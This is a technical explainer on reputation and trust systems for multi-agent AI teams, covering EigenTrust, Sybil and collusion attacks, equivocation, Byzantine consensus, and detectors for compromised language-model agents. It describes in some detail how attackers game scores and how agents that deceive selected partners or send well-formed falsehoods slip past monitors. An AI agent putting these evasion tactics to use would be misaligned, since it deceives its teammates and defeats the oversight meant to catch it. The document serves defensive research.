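Coder's rating of Researcher's messages is one receiver's opinion, whichever scoring method Coder uses. Other agents could learn from that rating instead of evaluating Researcher themselves, and Coder could learn from their ratings. A reputation system combines the ratings on individual links into one score per agent, which turns the matrix w(*i*,*j*) into the vector t(*j*).

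The simplest way to combine ratings is the plain average that gave Researcher 0.6 from Coder's 0.8 and Reviewer's 0.4. But it weights every rater equally, so whoever can add raters controls the score. An attacker who registers ten false agents, each rating Researcher at 1, raises the average to 0.93. If each rates Researcher at 0, the average falls to 0.10.

It would be better to give more weight to ratings from reputable agents. Each agent's score then depends on the scores of its raters, so a computer can start with a guess for every score and recalculate until the scores stop changing.

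### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, applied this idea in 2003 to file-sharing networks, where some users offered fake or infected files. The basic version of EigenTrust works as follows:

1. Each agent *i* subtracts the number of bad outcomes it has had with agent *j* from the number of good ones. The result is s(*i*,*j*).
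2. The method replaces negative results with zero and divides each by the rater's total, so that every agent's ratings of the others add up to 1. These are the normalised ratings w(*i*,*j*).
3. All *n* agents start with the same score, 1/*n*.
4. An agent's new score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the rater's current score: t(*j*) = Σᵢ w(*i*,*j*) t(*i*).
5. The method repeats step 4 until the scores settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 users, this took fewer than ten rounds.

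Every agent has a total of 1 to give out, so no agent can gain influence by exaggerating its ratings. But normalising also loses information. Coder received seven good reports and one bad one from Researcher, which gives 6. Reviewer received three good and five bad, which gives −2 and is changed to zero, the same value Reviewer would have for an agent it had never dealt with. An agent that finds all its partners mediocre also gives the same normalised ratings as one that finds them all excellent.

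One repetition adds the views of the agents that Coder trusts, the next adds the views of the agents they trust, and so on. Kamvar and colleagues show that, in a suitably connected network, the calculation ends up with the same list of scores whichever agent it starts from.

### Four agents, one of them deceived

Suppose agent D deals honestly with A and B but deceives C. A, B and D each give every other agent a rating of 1/3. C gives A and B ratings of 1/2 each and gives D 0.

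| Round | A and B (each) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.278 | 0.250 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.282 | 0.250 | 0.185 |
| Final | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0.1875 |

D comes last, but its score doesn't show that C has no trust in it. D would get the same score if A, B and C each gave it about 23% of their trust, or if D had been honest with everyone and C had lied about it.

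Reporting the deception lowers C's rank, although C did nothing wrong. If C had rated the others equally, all four agents would have scored 0.25. In this network, C scores 0.25 whatever ratings it gives, but the trust it withheld from D went to A and B, which now rank above it. C can keep its share of first place only by rating D as highly as the others.

In his lecture notes *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) calls a ranking method monotonic if receiving more trust never lowers an agent's rank. He gives a theorem that no monotonic method that treats all agents alike can stop agents from improving their rank by misreporting whom they trust.

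Kamvar and colleagues suggest that agents could mix the shared score with their own ratings. If C weighted the two equally, its score for D would fall to 0.09 and its score for A would rise to 0.39. This protects C but doesn't warn A and B. One number also can't represent expertise in several fields, which is why *TrustFlow* (2026) gives each agent a vector of scores.

### Mutual praise and pre-trusted agents

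Agents can also inflate one another's scores. Suppose A, B and C are honest and rate one another equally, except that C also gives 10% of its trust to E, which once did C a small favour. E and its accomplice F trust only each other. In every round, some of C's reputation passes to E, and none returns to the honest agents. Under basic EigenTrust, E and F eventually have all the reputation in the network.

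Kamvar and colleagues prevent this by choosing some pre-trusted agents, such as the network's founders, and giving them a fixed share *a* of all reputation in every round:

t(*j*) = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ w(*i*,*j*) t(*i*) + *a* p(*j*).

Here p(*j*) is agent *j*'s part of that fixed share, which is zero unless *j* is pre-trusted. If A is the only pre-trusted agent and *a* is 0.2, E and F together get about 10% of the reputation. If *a* is 0.05, they get 38%. A higher *a* therefore gives more protection, but it also ties the scores more closely to the pre-trusted agents' opinions. The protection fails if one of those agents joins the attackers.

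In the original simulations, 40% of users formed a group that offered only fake files and praised its own members. About 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust, compared with about 10% with it. Honest users' mistakes accounted for much of that 10%, since 5% of downloads were bad even without attackers.

The group's attackers did better when they supplied genuine files half the time, and 28% of downloads were then fake despite EigenTrust. Dividing the work was more efficient still. Some attackers, whom Kamvar and colleagues call spies, earned good reputations by supplying only genuine files and used those reputations to endorse accomplices who supplied only fakes. This produced around 5,000 fake downloads for 500 genuine uploads, twice as many as the first strategy.

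EigenTrust can't deal with an attacker that sends one infected file in every hundred, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. They thought this mattered little because people mostly shared music and films, but it matters much more for a team that shares code. If 99 of Researcher's packages are good and one is malicious, Coder's count for Researcher is still 98 (99 minus 1).

Systems that rank agents by how often others use them have a similar weakness. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulates a group of five to ten mediocre agents that keep calling one another. Of the methods tested, ranking by usage alone gave this group the most weight. Adding competence, delay, cost and risk to the ranking reduced the group's weight substantially, but somebody has to measure these reliably.

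### New names and false reviewers

An agent with a bad record may be able to return under a new name, a tactic called whitewashing. Under the simple counting formula, an agent whose score has fallen to 0.27 can go back to 0.5 by registering again. EigenTrust gives newcomers a score of zero, so to give them a chance to prove themselves, users in the simulations chose a source with no reputation 10% of the time. An attacker can exploit this by creating thousands of identities and using each one to send a single fake file before discarding the identity. These false identities also crowd out honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making identities harder to create, for example by requiring a puzzle that computers can't solve, though modern AI has made such puzzles much less effective.

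False identities can also act as reviewers, and they already do on ERC-8004, a public registry for AI agents. The registry launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and lets clients score agents they have used. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined its records on three blockchains up to mid-May.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation |
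|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

An agent's owner can't rate it from addresses that the registry associates with the agent, but can from other addresses. The researchers flagged reviewers for coordinated behaviour, which doesn't prove that they share an owner, so some may be genuine. The low costs are harder to dismiss. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the registry, as it stood, couldn't serve as a trust signal, partly because few reviews had any link to a verifiable transaction.

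### Honest agents with low scores

A low score doesn't show that an agent is malicious. Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024), in *Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents*, point out that EigenTrust can fail to distinguish malicious agents from honest ones that perform poorly, since both get low scores. They found the problem especially serious when there are several separate groups of colluding agents.

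One remedy is to judge agents in groups instead of individually. The method first clusters agents by how similar and how high their trust in each other is, so two agents that rate each other highly tend to end up together. It then calculates every agent's reputation, removes any cluster whose average reputation is at or below a threshold, and recalculates the reputations of the remaining agents.

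In their eight-agent example, the clusters are four pairs:

| Pair | Average reputation, first pass | Average reputation, second pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.06 | removed |
| 7 and 8 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.11, the first pass removes agents 5 and 6, which had given agents 3 and 4 very high ratings. Without those ratings, agents 3 and 4 drop to 0.10, so the second pass removes them too.

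The result in this example also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.13, the first pass would have removed the honest agents 7 and 8 as well, and at 0.09, agents 3 and 4 would have stayed. Cotronei and colleagues acknowledge that the administrator sets the threshold arbitrarily. A value that works for one network won't suit a much larger one, because the reputations add up to 1 and so the average shrinks as agents join.

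They compared the clustering method with their own earlier variant of EigenTrust, not with the original. In simulations with 10,000 agents, of which 25% were malicious, the share of flagged agents that were really malicious rose from 77% to 97%. If both methods caught all 2,500 malicious agents, the older one would also have flagged about 750 honest agents and the clustering method about 80. With fewer malicious agents, the older method's share fell as low as 15%, while the clustering method's stayed at 89% or above. The clustering method took about 1,700 seconds and the older one just over 100. All the data were simulated, so the results don't show how well the method would work against colluders who avoid obvious mutual praise.

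### Why copying the network defeats a symmetric score

A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that swapping two agents' names just swaps their scores. In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that in networks where anyone can create identities for free, no symmetric function can stop an agent from improving its rank with Sybil identities, apart from trivial functions such as one that gives every agent the same score.

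The proof uses a copy of the network. In the four-agent case, D ranks last with 0.1875. Its owner creates four false agents, A\*, B\*, C\* and D\*, and has them rate one another exactly as A, B, C and D do. The network now has two identical halves with no ratings between them. A symmetric function cannot distinguish A from A\*, so it must give them the same score. D's owner therefore controls an agent, A\*, that ties for first place although no honest agent has rated it.

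If EigenTrust starts from equal scores and has no pre-trusted agents, each half gets half of the reputation. D's owner controls all of one half and D in the other, so the owner's share rises from 19% to about 59%. The same attack works on any non-trivial symmetric function, because the owner can copy any network being scored. According to Loiseau, the theorem still holds even if an attacker can add only one false identity.

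*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) makes the same argument for web pages. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking pages, resembles EigenTrust, but its standard form gives every page an equal fixed share of the score. The paper shows that a spammer can game any ranking for free unless the ranking uses a set of trusted pages.

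This undermines a claim by Balija and colleagues, who suggest that their version of PageRank for a web of agents resists Sybil identities, although they allow the fixed share to be equal for all agents. Like their averaging formula, it applies the ratings in the wrong direction, so with equal fixed shares it gives every agent the same score. Correcting the direction would produce ordinary PageRank, which a spammer can exploit just by creating more agents.

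An agent-level score for an open network therefore needs something besides ratings, such as a cost for each identity or a list of trusted agents. EigenTrust with pre-trusted agents isn't symmetric, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. It still gives one score per agent, but the score depends on which agents its designers chose to trust. The theorem matters less for the example team, as long as its operator creates all five agents and nobody else can add one. An attacker would then have to compromise an existing agent.

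### Scores from one agent's viewpoint

Cheng and Friedman also showed that some functions computed from a single agent's viewpoint resist Sybil identities. One of these is maximum flow, which treats each rating as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust. An agent's score is the most water that could flow to it from the judging agent.

Suppose Reviewer gives Coder a trust of 5 and Researcher a trust of 2, and Coder gives Researcher a trust of 4. From Reviewer's viewpoint, Coder scores 5 and Researcher scores 6, which is 2 directly plus 4 through Coder. If an attacker controls Coder and creates a thousand identities that all praise it, Coder still scores 5, because any flow to Coder or its false identities must leave Reviewer, and only 5 units can reach them.

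But Coder can still improve its rank by withdrawing its trust in Researcher, which lowers Researcher's score from 6 to 2 and puts Coder ahead. Loiseau therefore describes maximum flow as protecting scores but not rankings.

PathRank protects both. It ranks agents by their distance from the judging agent, where a strong rating counts as a short step. Coder can lengthen only routes that pass through it, and these lead to agents that are farther away and so already rank below it.

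Like the local metrics on Epinions, these functions can give an agent different scores for different evaluators instead of one score for everyone, and they can't score an agent that no chain of ratings reaches. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) argue that networks whose members do work for one another need stronger conditions than Cheng and Friedman's to withstand the most profitable Sybil attacks.

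As a compromise, Farach-Colton and colleagues calculate PageRank separately from several trusted pages, take the lowest result for each page and rescale these results to add up to 1. A page next to one trusted page then gains little unless it also ranks well from the others. This produces a single shared ranking, but it resists spam somewhat less than a ranking from one viewpoint.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* limits how much damage each malicious user can do. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible preferences. A per-user limit helps less against an adversary that can create unlimited users.

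### Attacks on nodes and attacks on edges

A method that starts from trusted agents can be no more reliable than the ratings that lead away from them. In a 1998 paper on how to decide which public keys are genuine, Raph Levien and Alexander Aiken distinguished two ways to attack a network of such ratings. In a node attack, the adversary takes control of an existing member and can issue any ratings in its name. In an edge attack, the adversary gains only one rating, for example by tricking an honest member into vouching for a false identity.

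C's favourable rating of E was the result of an edge attack. The damage from such attacks depends on how much trust crosses from honest agents to false ones, not on how many false ones there are. With maximum flow, the false identities can't receive more than the combined width of the ratings that cross. EigenTrust has a similar limit if all the pre-trusted agents are honest. If *L* is the reputation that crosses in each round, before the method deducts the fixed share, the false identities' total share is at most

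*L*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

C's score is about 0.256, and C gives a tenth of it to E, so *L* is about 0.026. With *a* = 0.2, the limit is four times that, or 10%, which is exactly what E and F receive. If E and F created a million more accomplices, all of them would have to share the same 10%.

The limit is useful only if ratings from honest agents are hard to get. If an agent automatically gives a good rating after every successful job, an attacker can earn good ratings by doing a few small jobs well. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses payments as evidence of trust. It studies 66 million payments between agents, worth $6.1 million, and rates each service provider from the buyer's own trusted network, in one version by maximum flow. In tests with simulated attackers and 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times as hard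 as manipulating a standard method based on similarity between buyers. However, the average payment was only about nine cents, so even that 20% might be a small sum to a determined attacker.

A node attack can do much more damage. If the attacker takes over C and transfers all of C's trust to E, the share held by E and F rises from 10% to 53%. C keeps another 13%, because A and B still trust it, so the attacker controls two thirds of the network's reputation without creating any new identities. The more reputable an agent is, the more valuable it is to an attacker. Farach-Colton and colleagues note that a search engine can make a page harder to take over by assigning a person to watch it. A team could also assign people to watch its most trusted agents.

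## Agents that treat their partners differently

Anyone monitoring a highly trusted agent has to choose which of its conversations to read, and a compromised agent can behave well in most of them.

Selective misbehaviour means deliberately giving some partners worse service or less truthful messages than others. Equivocation means sending conflicting messages to receivers who should have got the same one. For example, Researcher equivocates if it tells Coder that a package is malicious and tells Reviewer that the same package is safe. Coder and Reviewer can discover this by comparing their messages. But if Researcher tells Coder the truth about some packages and lies to Reviewer about different ones, they have no messages about the same package to compare.

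An agent that equivocates can also do harm without treating any partner worse than the others. If Planner tells half of a team to deploy and the other half to wait, each order may be reasonable on its own, but the team can't follow both.

### Honest differences

A contradiction between an agent's messages to different partners is better evidence of equivocation than a difference in length, detail or subject. An agent might send Coder a list of function names and Reviewer a list of security holes, and both lists could be true. But if it gives them conflicting verdicts on the same version of the same package, at least one verdict must be false.

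Language models also contradict themselves by accident. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that classical methods for tolerating Byzantine faults don't apply to these models, because they assume deterministic and verifiable behaviour, while a model's output varies between runs. Suppose Researcher's model is sound but gets 5% of its verdicts wrong at random. If it answers Coder and Reviewer separately, they will get conflicting verdicts 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95).

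The survey's conclusion is too broad, because ordinary software around the model can be deterministic. Researcher's software could call the model once and send the same bytes to both receivers. Any difference between the two copies would then indicate equivocation or a link fault, rather than chance variation in the model's answers.

### One deceived partner in ten

Suppose Researcher works in a larger team and sends equal numbers of reports to ten coders. It always deceives one of them and always tells the other nine the truth. Its fault rate is 10% overall but 100% on the link to the deceived coder.

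After Researcher has sent 20 reports to each coder, the counting formula gives it an agent-level score of 181/202, or about 0.90. The deceived coder's score for Researcher is 1/22, or about 0.05. A team that removes agents below 0.3 would keep Researcher, and more evidence wouldn't change that, because the agent-level score would settle at 0.9.

The deceived coder needs very little evidence to notice the deception. If a sound Researcher gets 5% of reports wrong, the chance that its first three reports to a particular coder are all wrong is 1 in 8,000. The chance that this happens to at least one of the ten coders is about 1 in 800.

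### The cost of separate records

Separate records are inefficient when an agent treats everyone alike. Suppose sound agents get 5% of their reports wrong, and compromised agents get 20% wrong with every partner. The team flags an agent if more than 12.5% of its checked reports are wrong, which is halfway between the two rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of a wrong verdict after *n* independent checks is at most

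exp(−2*n* × 0.075²).

This falls to 1% at about 410 checks. Each of the ten coders has to check only 41 reports if they pool their results, but all 410 if each judges its own link alone.

Ten separate tests also give a sound agent ten chances to fail. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is almost 10%. To bring this back to 1%, the team has to lower the false-alarm rate of each test to 0.1%, which takes 615 checks per link.

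| | Pooled | Separate, 1% per link | Separate, 1% for all ten links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per link | 41 | 410 | 615 |
| Checks in total | 410 | 4,100 | 6,150 |
| Chance of wrongly flagging a sound agent | at most 1% | up to about 10% | at most 1% |

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates how many checks are needed here. An exact calculation shows that about 160 are enough for a 1% error rate, but pooling still reduces the work by a factor of ten.

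However, the pooled test would clear the Researcher that always deceives one coder, since its overall rate of 10% is below the cut-off. After 410 checks, there is roughly a 4% chance that its measured rate will exceed the cut-off by luck. After 4,100 checks, there is almost no chance of this, so more checks make the team more confident in the wrong verdict.

A subtler attacker is harder for either test to detect. If Researcher makes errors in 20% of its reports to one coder and 5% of its other reports, its overall error rate is 6.5%, close to that of a sound agent. Pooling the coders' evidence would hide the attack, so the targeted coder would have to collect all the evidence itself.

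A team can compromise by starting each link's tally from the agent's overall record. If 95% of Researcher's reports have been good, a new partner could begin with 9.5 imaginary good outcomes and 0.5 bad ones, which gives Researcher a starting score of 0.95 instead of 0.5. But if Researcher then deceived this partner every time, the score would take 22 reports to fall below 0.3, compared with two under the plain formula. The more imaginary outcomes the team uses, the longer a good reputation with others can protect an agent that deceives a new partner.

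### Turning honest agents against one another

The deceived coder could warn the other nine, but their own experience would contradict the warning. *Defense of trust management vulnerabilities in distributed networks* (Sun, Han and Liu, 2008) describes the conflicting-behaviour attack, which exploits this problem. The attacker treats some agents well and others badly, so that honest agents disagree about it and come to distrust one another's reports.

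For example, take a network of ten honest agents and four attackers. The attackers treat five of the honest agents well and the other five badly. Each agent also scores the others as reporters, by counting how often their ratings of third parties match its own. These are the scores that a well-treated honest agent would give:

| Reporter | Matching ratings | Score as a reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Another well-treated honest agent | 12 of 12 | 0.93 |
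| A mistreated honest agent | 8 of 12 | 0.64 |
| An attacker that repeats what the listener already believes | 12 of 12 | 0.93 |

The attackers look like better reporters than half of the honest agents. If the attackers mistreated only two honest agents instead of five, the other eight honest agents would give those two the lowest reporting scores in the network, even though the two agents' warnings were true.

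One defence is to stop treating disagreement about a third agent as evidence against the reporter, but then a liar could falsely accuse sound agents without losing credibility. Five honest victims of an attacker can send exactly the same ratings as five liars accusing a sound agent. Signed messages help because a victim can forward the false report it received. This only works if others can verify that the report is false, and it can't prove that an agent withheld information.

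Sun and colleagues studied networks of wireless devices and sensors. In an earlier paper, *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2006), they used trust scores to choose routes through such networks. Their simulations showed much better throughput and effective detection of malicious devices. But in 2014, Wang, Muller and colleagues concluded in *Towards Robust and Effective Trust Management for Security* that several known attacks still had no effective solution. One was discrimination, in which an attacker treats some partners differently from others.

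### What a team gains when nobody can equivocate

Private links let an agent equivocate. *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Arbitrary Directed Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Tseng and Vaidya, 2019) gives the example of a faulty agent that reports a 0 to one neighbour and a 1 to another. Neither neighbour hears the other's message. On a shared radio channel, both would hear both messages and notice the conflict. The local broadcast model describes such a channel, where all of an agent's neighbours receive identical copies of everything it transmits.

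With local broadcast, a team needs only three agents to tolerate one bad agent, compared with four on private links, because Planner can't send two versions of an order and each receiver can rely on what it heard directly.

In *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model*, Khan and Vaidya (2019) completed the proof of the exact requirement for networks with two-way links and messages that arrive on time. To survive *f* bad agents, the network must have a node-connectivity of at least ⌊3*f*/2⌋ + 1, and every agent must have at least 2*f* neighbours. Private links require a connectivity of at least 2*f* + 1 and at least 3*f* + 1 agents (see table).

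| Bad agents | Connectivity, private links | Connectivity, local broadcast | Fewest agents, private links | Fewest agents, local broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 13 | 9 |

Five agents in a ring can tolerate one bad agent among them if they use local broadcast, but not if their links are private.

Khan and Vaidya's method has the agents agree on a 0 or a 1 by testing every possible set of culprits in turn:

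1. The agents pick a set of up to *f* suspects and send their current values through the whole network.
2. Each agent estimates who sent a 0 and who sent a 1, using only paths whose relays aren't suspects.
3. A fixed rule decides which of the two groups should keep its value. An agent in the other group switches only if the same value reaches it from *f* + 1 different agents, by paths that share no agent except the receiver.
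4. The agents repeat this for every other set of suspects.

At most *f* of those *f* + 1 paths can include a bad agent, so a sound agent never adopts a value that only bad agents hold. Eventually the suspects include all the bad agents, and the sound agents then reach agreement and keep it. But the number of possible sets of suspects grows quickly. With 20 agents and up to three suspects, there are 1,351 sets. If each set takes 20 rounds of messages, the method needs about 27,000 rounds.

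One-way links require stricter conditions. Khan, Tseng and Vaidya show that however the agents are divided into two groups, at least one group must have *f* + 1 separate paths to each agent in the other that isn't a suspect. Under local broadcast, a suspect can start a path but can't relay messages along it. With private links, a suspect can't start a path either, because it might send different values along different paths. The example team fails even the local broadcast condition, because Planner hears only from Reviewer, so no two separate paths can reach it.

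### Why deadlines matter

The savings depend on messages arriving on time. In an asynchronous system, messages can take any length of time, so an agent can't tell a slow partner from one that has crashed. *Asynchronous Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan and Vaidya, 2019) studies agents that have to end up with nearly equal numbers, within the range of the sound agents' starting numbers. It proves that this still takes at least 3*f* + 1 agents and a connectivity of 2*f* + 1, as it does with private links.

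The argument for the number of agents can be illustrated with three agents, A, B and C, one of which may be bad. Their final numbers must be within 1 of each other.

- C has crashed, A starts with 0 and B starts with 10. A and B can't wait forever, so they have to settle on something without C. Suppose they choose 5.
- C is sound but slow, and both B and C start with 10. A is bad, and sends exactly what a sound agent with a starting value of 0 would send. The only acceptable answer is now 10, but B has received the same messages as before and settles on 5.

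If A and B had settled on 10 in the first case, the same argument would work with B as the liar. The bad agent never sends conflicting messages, so preventing equivocation doesn't help.

Language-model agents vary in how long they take to reply, so a team that wants the lower thresholds has to enforce deadlines and treat late messages as missing. It also needs a substitute for the shared radio channel, such as a log that every agent reads. The team then depends on whoever runs the log to show every agent the same entries.

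Preventing equivocation doesn't guarantee that language models will agree, either. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) used a simulator that delivered each agent's messages to all the others in identical form. The agents had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of their starting numbers. Even without bad agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models succeeded 75.4% of the time when its prompt didn't mention possible bad agents and 59.1% when it did. Adding bad agents reduced success further, mostly because groups ran out of rounds rather than agreeing on a wrong number. The models had only 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, so these rates probably understate what today's best models can do.

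### Judging what each receiver actually got

Each receiver can also judge the messages it receives, regardless of what the sender told other agents. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, allow for attackers that send inconsistent information to different neighbours. In their method, each agent uses its own model to score its own answer and every answer it receives. It then discards up to *F* of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, where *F* is the maximum number of bad neighbours it expects. It revises its answer using the rest.

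One experiment compared the new method with an earlier one that relies on each sender's stated confidence. Each team had four strong agents, two weaker ones and an attacker that always claimed full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent linked to every other, average accuracy fell from 69% to 14% under the earlier method but stayed at 69.5% under the new one.

The method scores each message separately for each receiver, so Researcher's good behaviour towards Coder can't improve the score of a lie to Reviewer. But it only suits questions where the receiver's model can detect a wrong answer. It also keeps no long-term record, so if Researcher lies to Reviewer every day, its earlier lies don't affect how the method scores the next one.

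### Different behaviour in different topics

An agent can also vary its behaviour by topic, for instance by doing good work on easy tasks to earn trust for valuable ones. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes MG-EigenTrust, which runs a version of EigenTrust separately for each topic. It gives a head start to agents that have put down a deposit or have good reputations in related topics, rather than to a fixed list of pre-trusted agents. If an agent's reputation varies a lot between topics, the system multiplies the credit from other topics by exp(−β × variance), where β sets the severity of the penalty. It can also confiscate or freeze an agent's deposit after proof of fraud (slashing).

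The researchers tested it in simulations with 100 agents and five topics. The attackers built reputations for writing code and then moved into security review, where they gave bad service.

| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random choice of agent | 21.8% |
| One EigenTrust score for all topics | 37.6% |
| Separate EigenTrust for each topic | 21.6% |
| MG-EigenTrust | 2.9% |
| MG-EigenTrust without the variance penalty | 2.9% |
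| MG-EigenTrust without slashing | 33.3% |

A single score for all topics did worse than choosing at random, because the attackers' reputation for writing code carried over to security review. The variance penalty made no practical difference, and almost all of the improvement came from slashing. Without slashing, MG-EigenTrust did worse than keeping the topics completely separate.

Zhang and colleagues explain that slashing dominated in this attack, and suggest that the penalty might matter more where proof of fraud is scarce. The penalty may also have had little effect because the scores are small. EigenTrust scores in a topic add up to 1, so with 100 agents they average about 0.01. An agent that scores 0.03 in two topics and 0 in the other three has a variance of about 0.0002. Even with β = 100, the penalty would reduce its credit by only about 2%, unless the system rescales the scores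 first.

Slashing depends on proof, which the simulation supplied automatically. When only a quarter of the bad service produced proof, the attack success rate rose to 8.7%, still well below the rates for the alternatives. A more serious problem is that the system flagged 55% of honest agents along with 95% of attackers. In a network with 80 honest agents and 20 attackers, it would flag 44 honest agents and 19 attackers. Zhang and colleagues say that real use would require better thresholds, a way to appeal and human oversight.

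MG-EigenTrust needs link-level data because it calculates each topic's scores from the ratings that agents give one another. But it combines those ratings into one score per agent per topic, and its penalty depends on how much an agent's scores vary between topics, not between partners. If Researcher deceives the same coder in every topic and treats the other nine well, its reputation may be equally good in all five topics, and its variance would then be zero. An honest specialist that is excellent at code and poor at creative writing has a higher variance and gets the larger penalty.

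The system could catch the first case by also measuring how much an agent's ratings vary between partners. Nine ratings of 1 and one of 0 have the same average as ten ratings of 0.9, but their variance is 0.09 rather than zero. The deceived coder may have asked harder questions, so a high variance would justify checking that link before confiscating anyone's deposit.

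## Detecting compromised language-model agents

Checking a link between language-model agents means examining the text sent over it. A busy team produces more text than a person can read, so several detectors now do this automatically. One system, by He and colleagues, combines a message detector, A-Trust, with a record for each agent. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces agreement and disagreement back from the team's final answer. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on examples of attacks, while *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one on normal conversations only.

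| Method | What it scores | What it judges | What it cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Trust with agent records | each message, for six qualities | the message, then its sender | the message, then the agent |
| Backward propagation (Wu and colleagues) | each link in each round, for agreement | the agent | everything the agent sends |
| G-Safeguard | each agent, from its replies and the messages it receives | the agent | the agent's outgoing links |
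| BlindGuard | each agent's reply, compared with the rest of the team | the agent | the agent's outgoing links |

The evidence comes from messages and links, but none of these methods gives a verdict on a link.

### Six qualities of a message

A-Trust derives six qualities of a good message from the rules of cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity and language quality. The data set built for A-Trust has more than 20,000 messages, and each bad message lacks exactly one of these qualities. For example, one reply to an arithmetic problem about apples is clear and well written but irrelevant, because it is about ancient honey and butterfly migration.

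The detector doesn't ask a language model for its opinion of a message. It measures how the model reads it. Components of the model called attention heads control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Llama 3.1 8B, the small open model that He and colleagues used, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. The detector works as follows:

1. The model reads the task, the earlier conversation and the new message.
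2. For each head, the software measures how much attention the last token pays to the tokens of the message.
3. It averages these values over the 32 layers, which leaves 32 numbers per message.
4. Six simple statistical models, one for each quality, turn the 32 numbers into six probabilities that something is wrong.
5. If any probability exceeds its threshold, the system blocks the message.

Untrustworthy messages tended to attract more attention than harmless ones, and different faults produced different patterns. The averaging in step 3 is crude, because heads that share a number in different layers have no special connection. The 32 numbers nevertheless separate most kinds of bad message well:

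| Quality | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 99% | 2% |
| Clarity | 98% | 9% |
| Language quality | 95% | 6% |
| Logical consistency | 95% | 9% |
| Freedom from bias | 93% | 10% |
| Factual accuracy | 91% | 33% |

Detection is by far the weakest for factual accuracy, because a model's attention can't reveal a fact that the model doesn't know. He et al. therefore use two thresholds for it. The system accepts messages that score below the lower threshold and rejects those that score above the higher one. For messages in between, it uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to check the claim with a web search.

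This weakness matters for the example team. If Researcher tells Coder that a malicious package is safe, the message is relevant, clear and grammatical, so only the factual score could catch it, and a web search may find nothing about a package that appeared last week. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss subtle, well-formed messages but expect these to have limited effect. That may be true in a debate over a quiz question, but it isn't true when a one-line recommendation puts malicious code into a program.

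In tests on live teams, the attention-based detector caught 77% to 90% of bad messages, depending on the attack, the task and the team's layout. GPT-4o, when asked to rate the same six qualities, caught only 50% to 68% and took about 12 seconds per message instead of 0.4. The detector also flagged 7% to 10% of messages in teams that were not under attack. That figure covers only questions the team got right, so the rate on harder questions could be higher.

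### A record for each agent

The system also records the time, scores and flags of every message each agent sends. If more than 80% of an agent's messages in the last 20 queries have flags, the system classifies the agent as malicious and removes it.

He and colleagues tested the filter and the removal rule on teams of four to six agents, all running on Llama 3.1 8B. The results below are for a chain of four agents that answered questions from StrategyQA, which require several unstated steps of reasoning. The figures for interception show the share of questions that the team refused to answer, which was the attacker's aim, and the other rows show the share of wrong answers.

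| Attack | No defence | Message filter | With agent removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception of messages | 90.3% | 20.8% | 1.8% |
| Altered agent instructions | 64.4% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Rewritten agent outputs | 62.6% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| Injected misinformation | 74.6% | 47.2% | 45.3% |
| No attack | 34.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |

The team got about a third of the questions wrong even without an attacker, so a perfect defence would have lowered the error rates in the middle three rows to about 35%. Most of the reduction came from the filter, and removing the agent added only one or two percentage points to it. Removal made a much larger difference against interception.

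The 80% rule makes accidental removals very unlikely. In this test the detector flagged 7.2% of messages when there was no attack. If it flags a sound agent's messages independently at that rate, and the agent sends one message per query, the chance of 17 or more flags in 20 is far below one in a trillion. Teams without an attacker had no removals. An agent whose usual style sets off the clarity detector every time would still be removed, because its false alarms wouldn't be independent.

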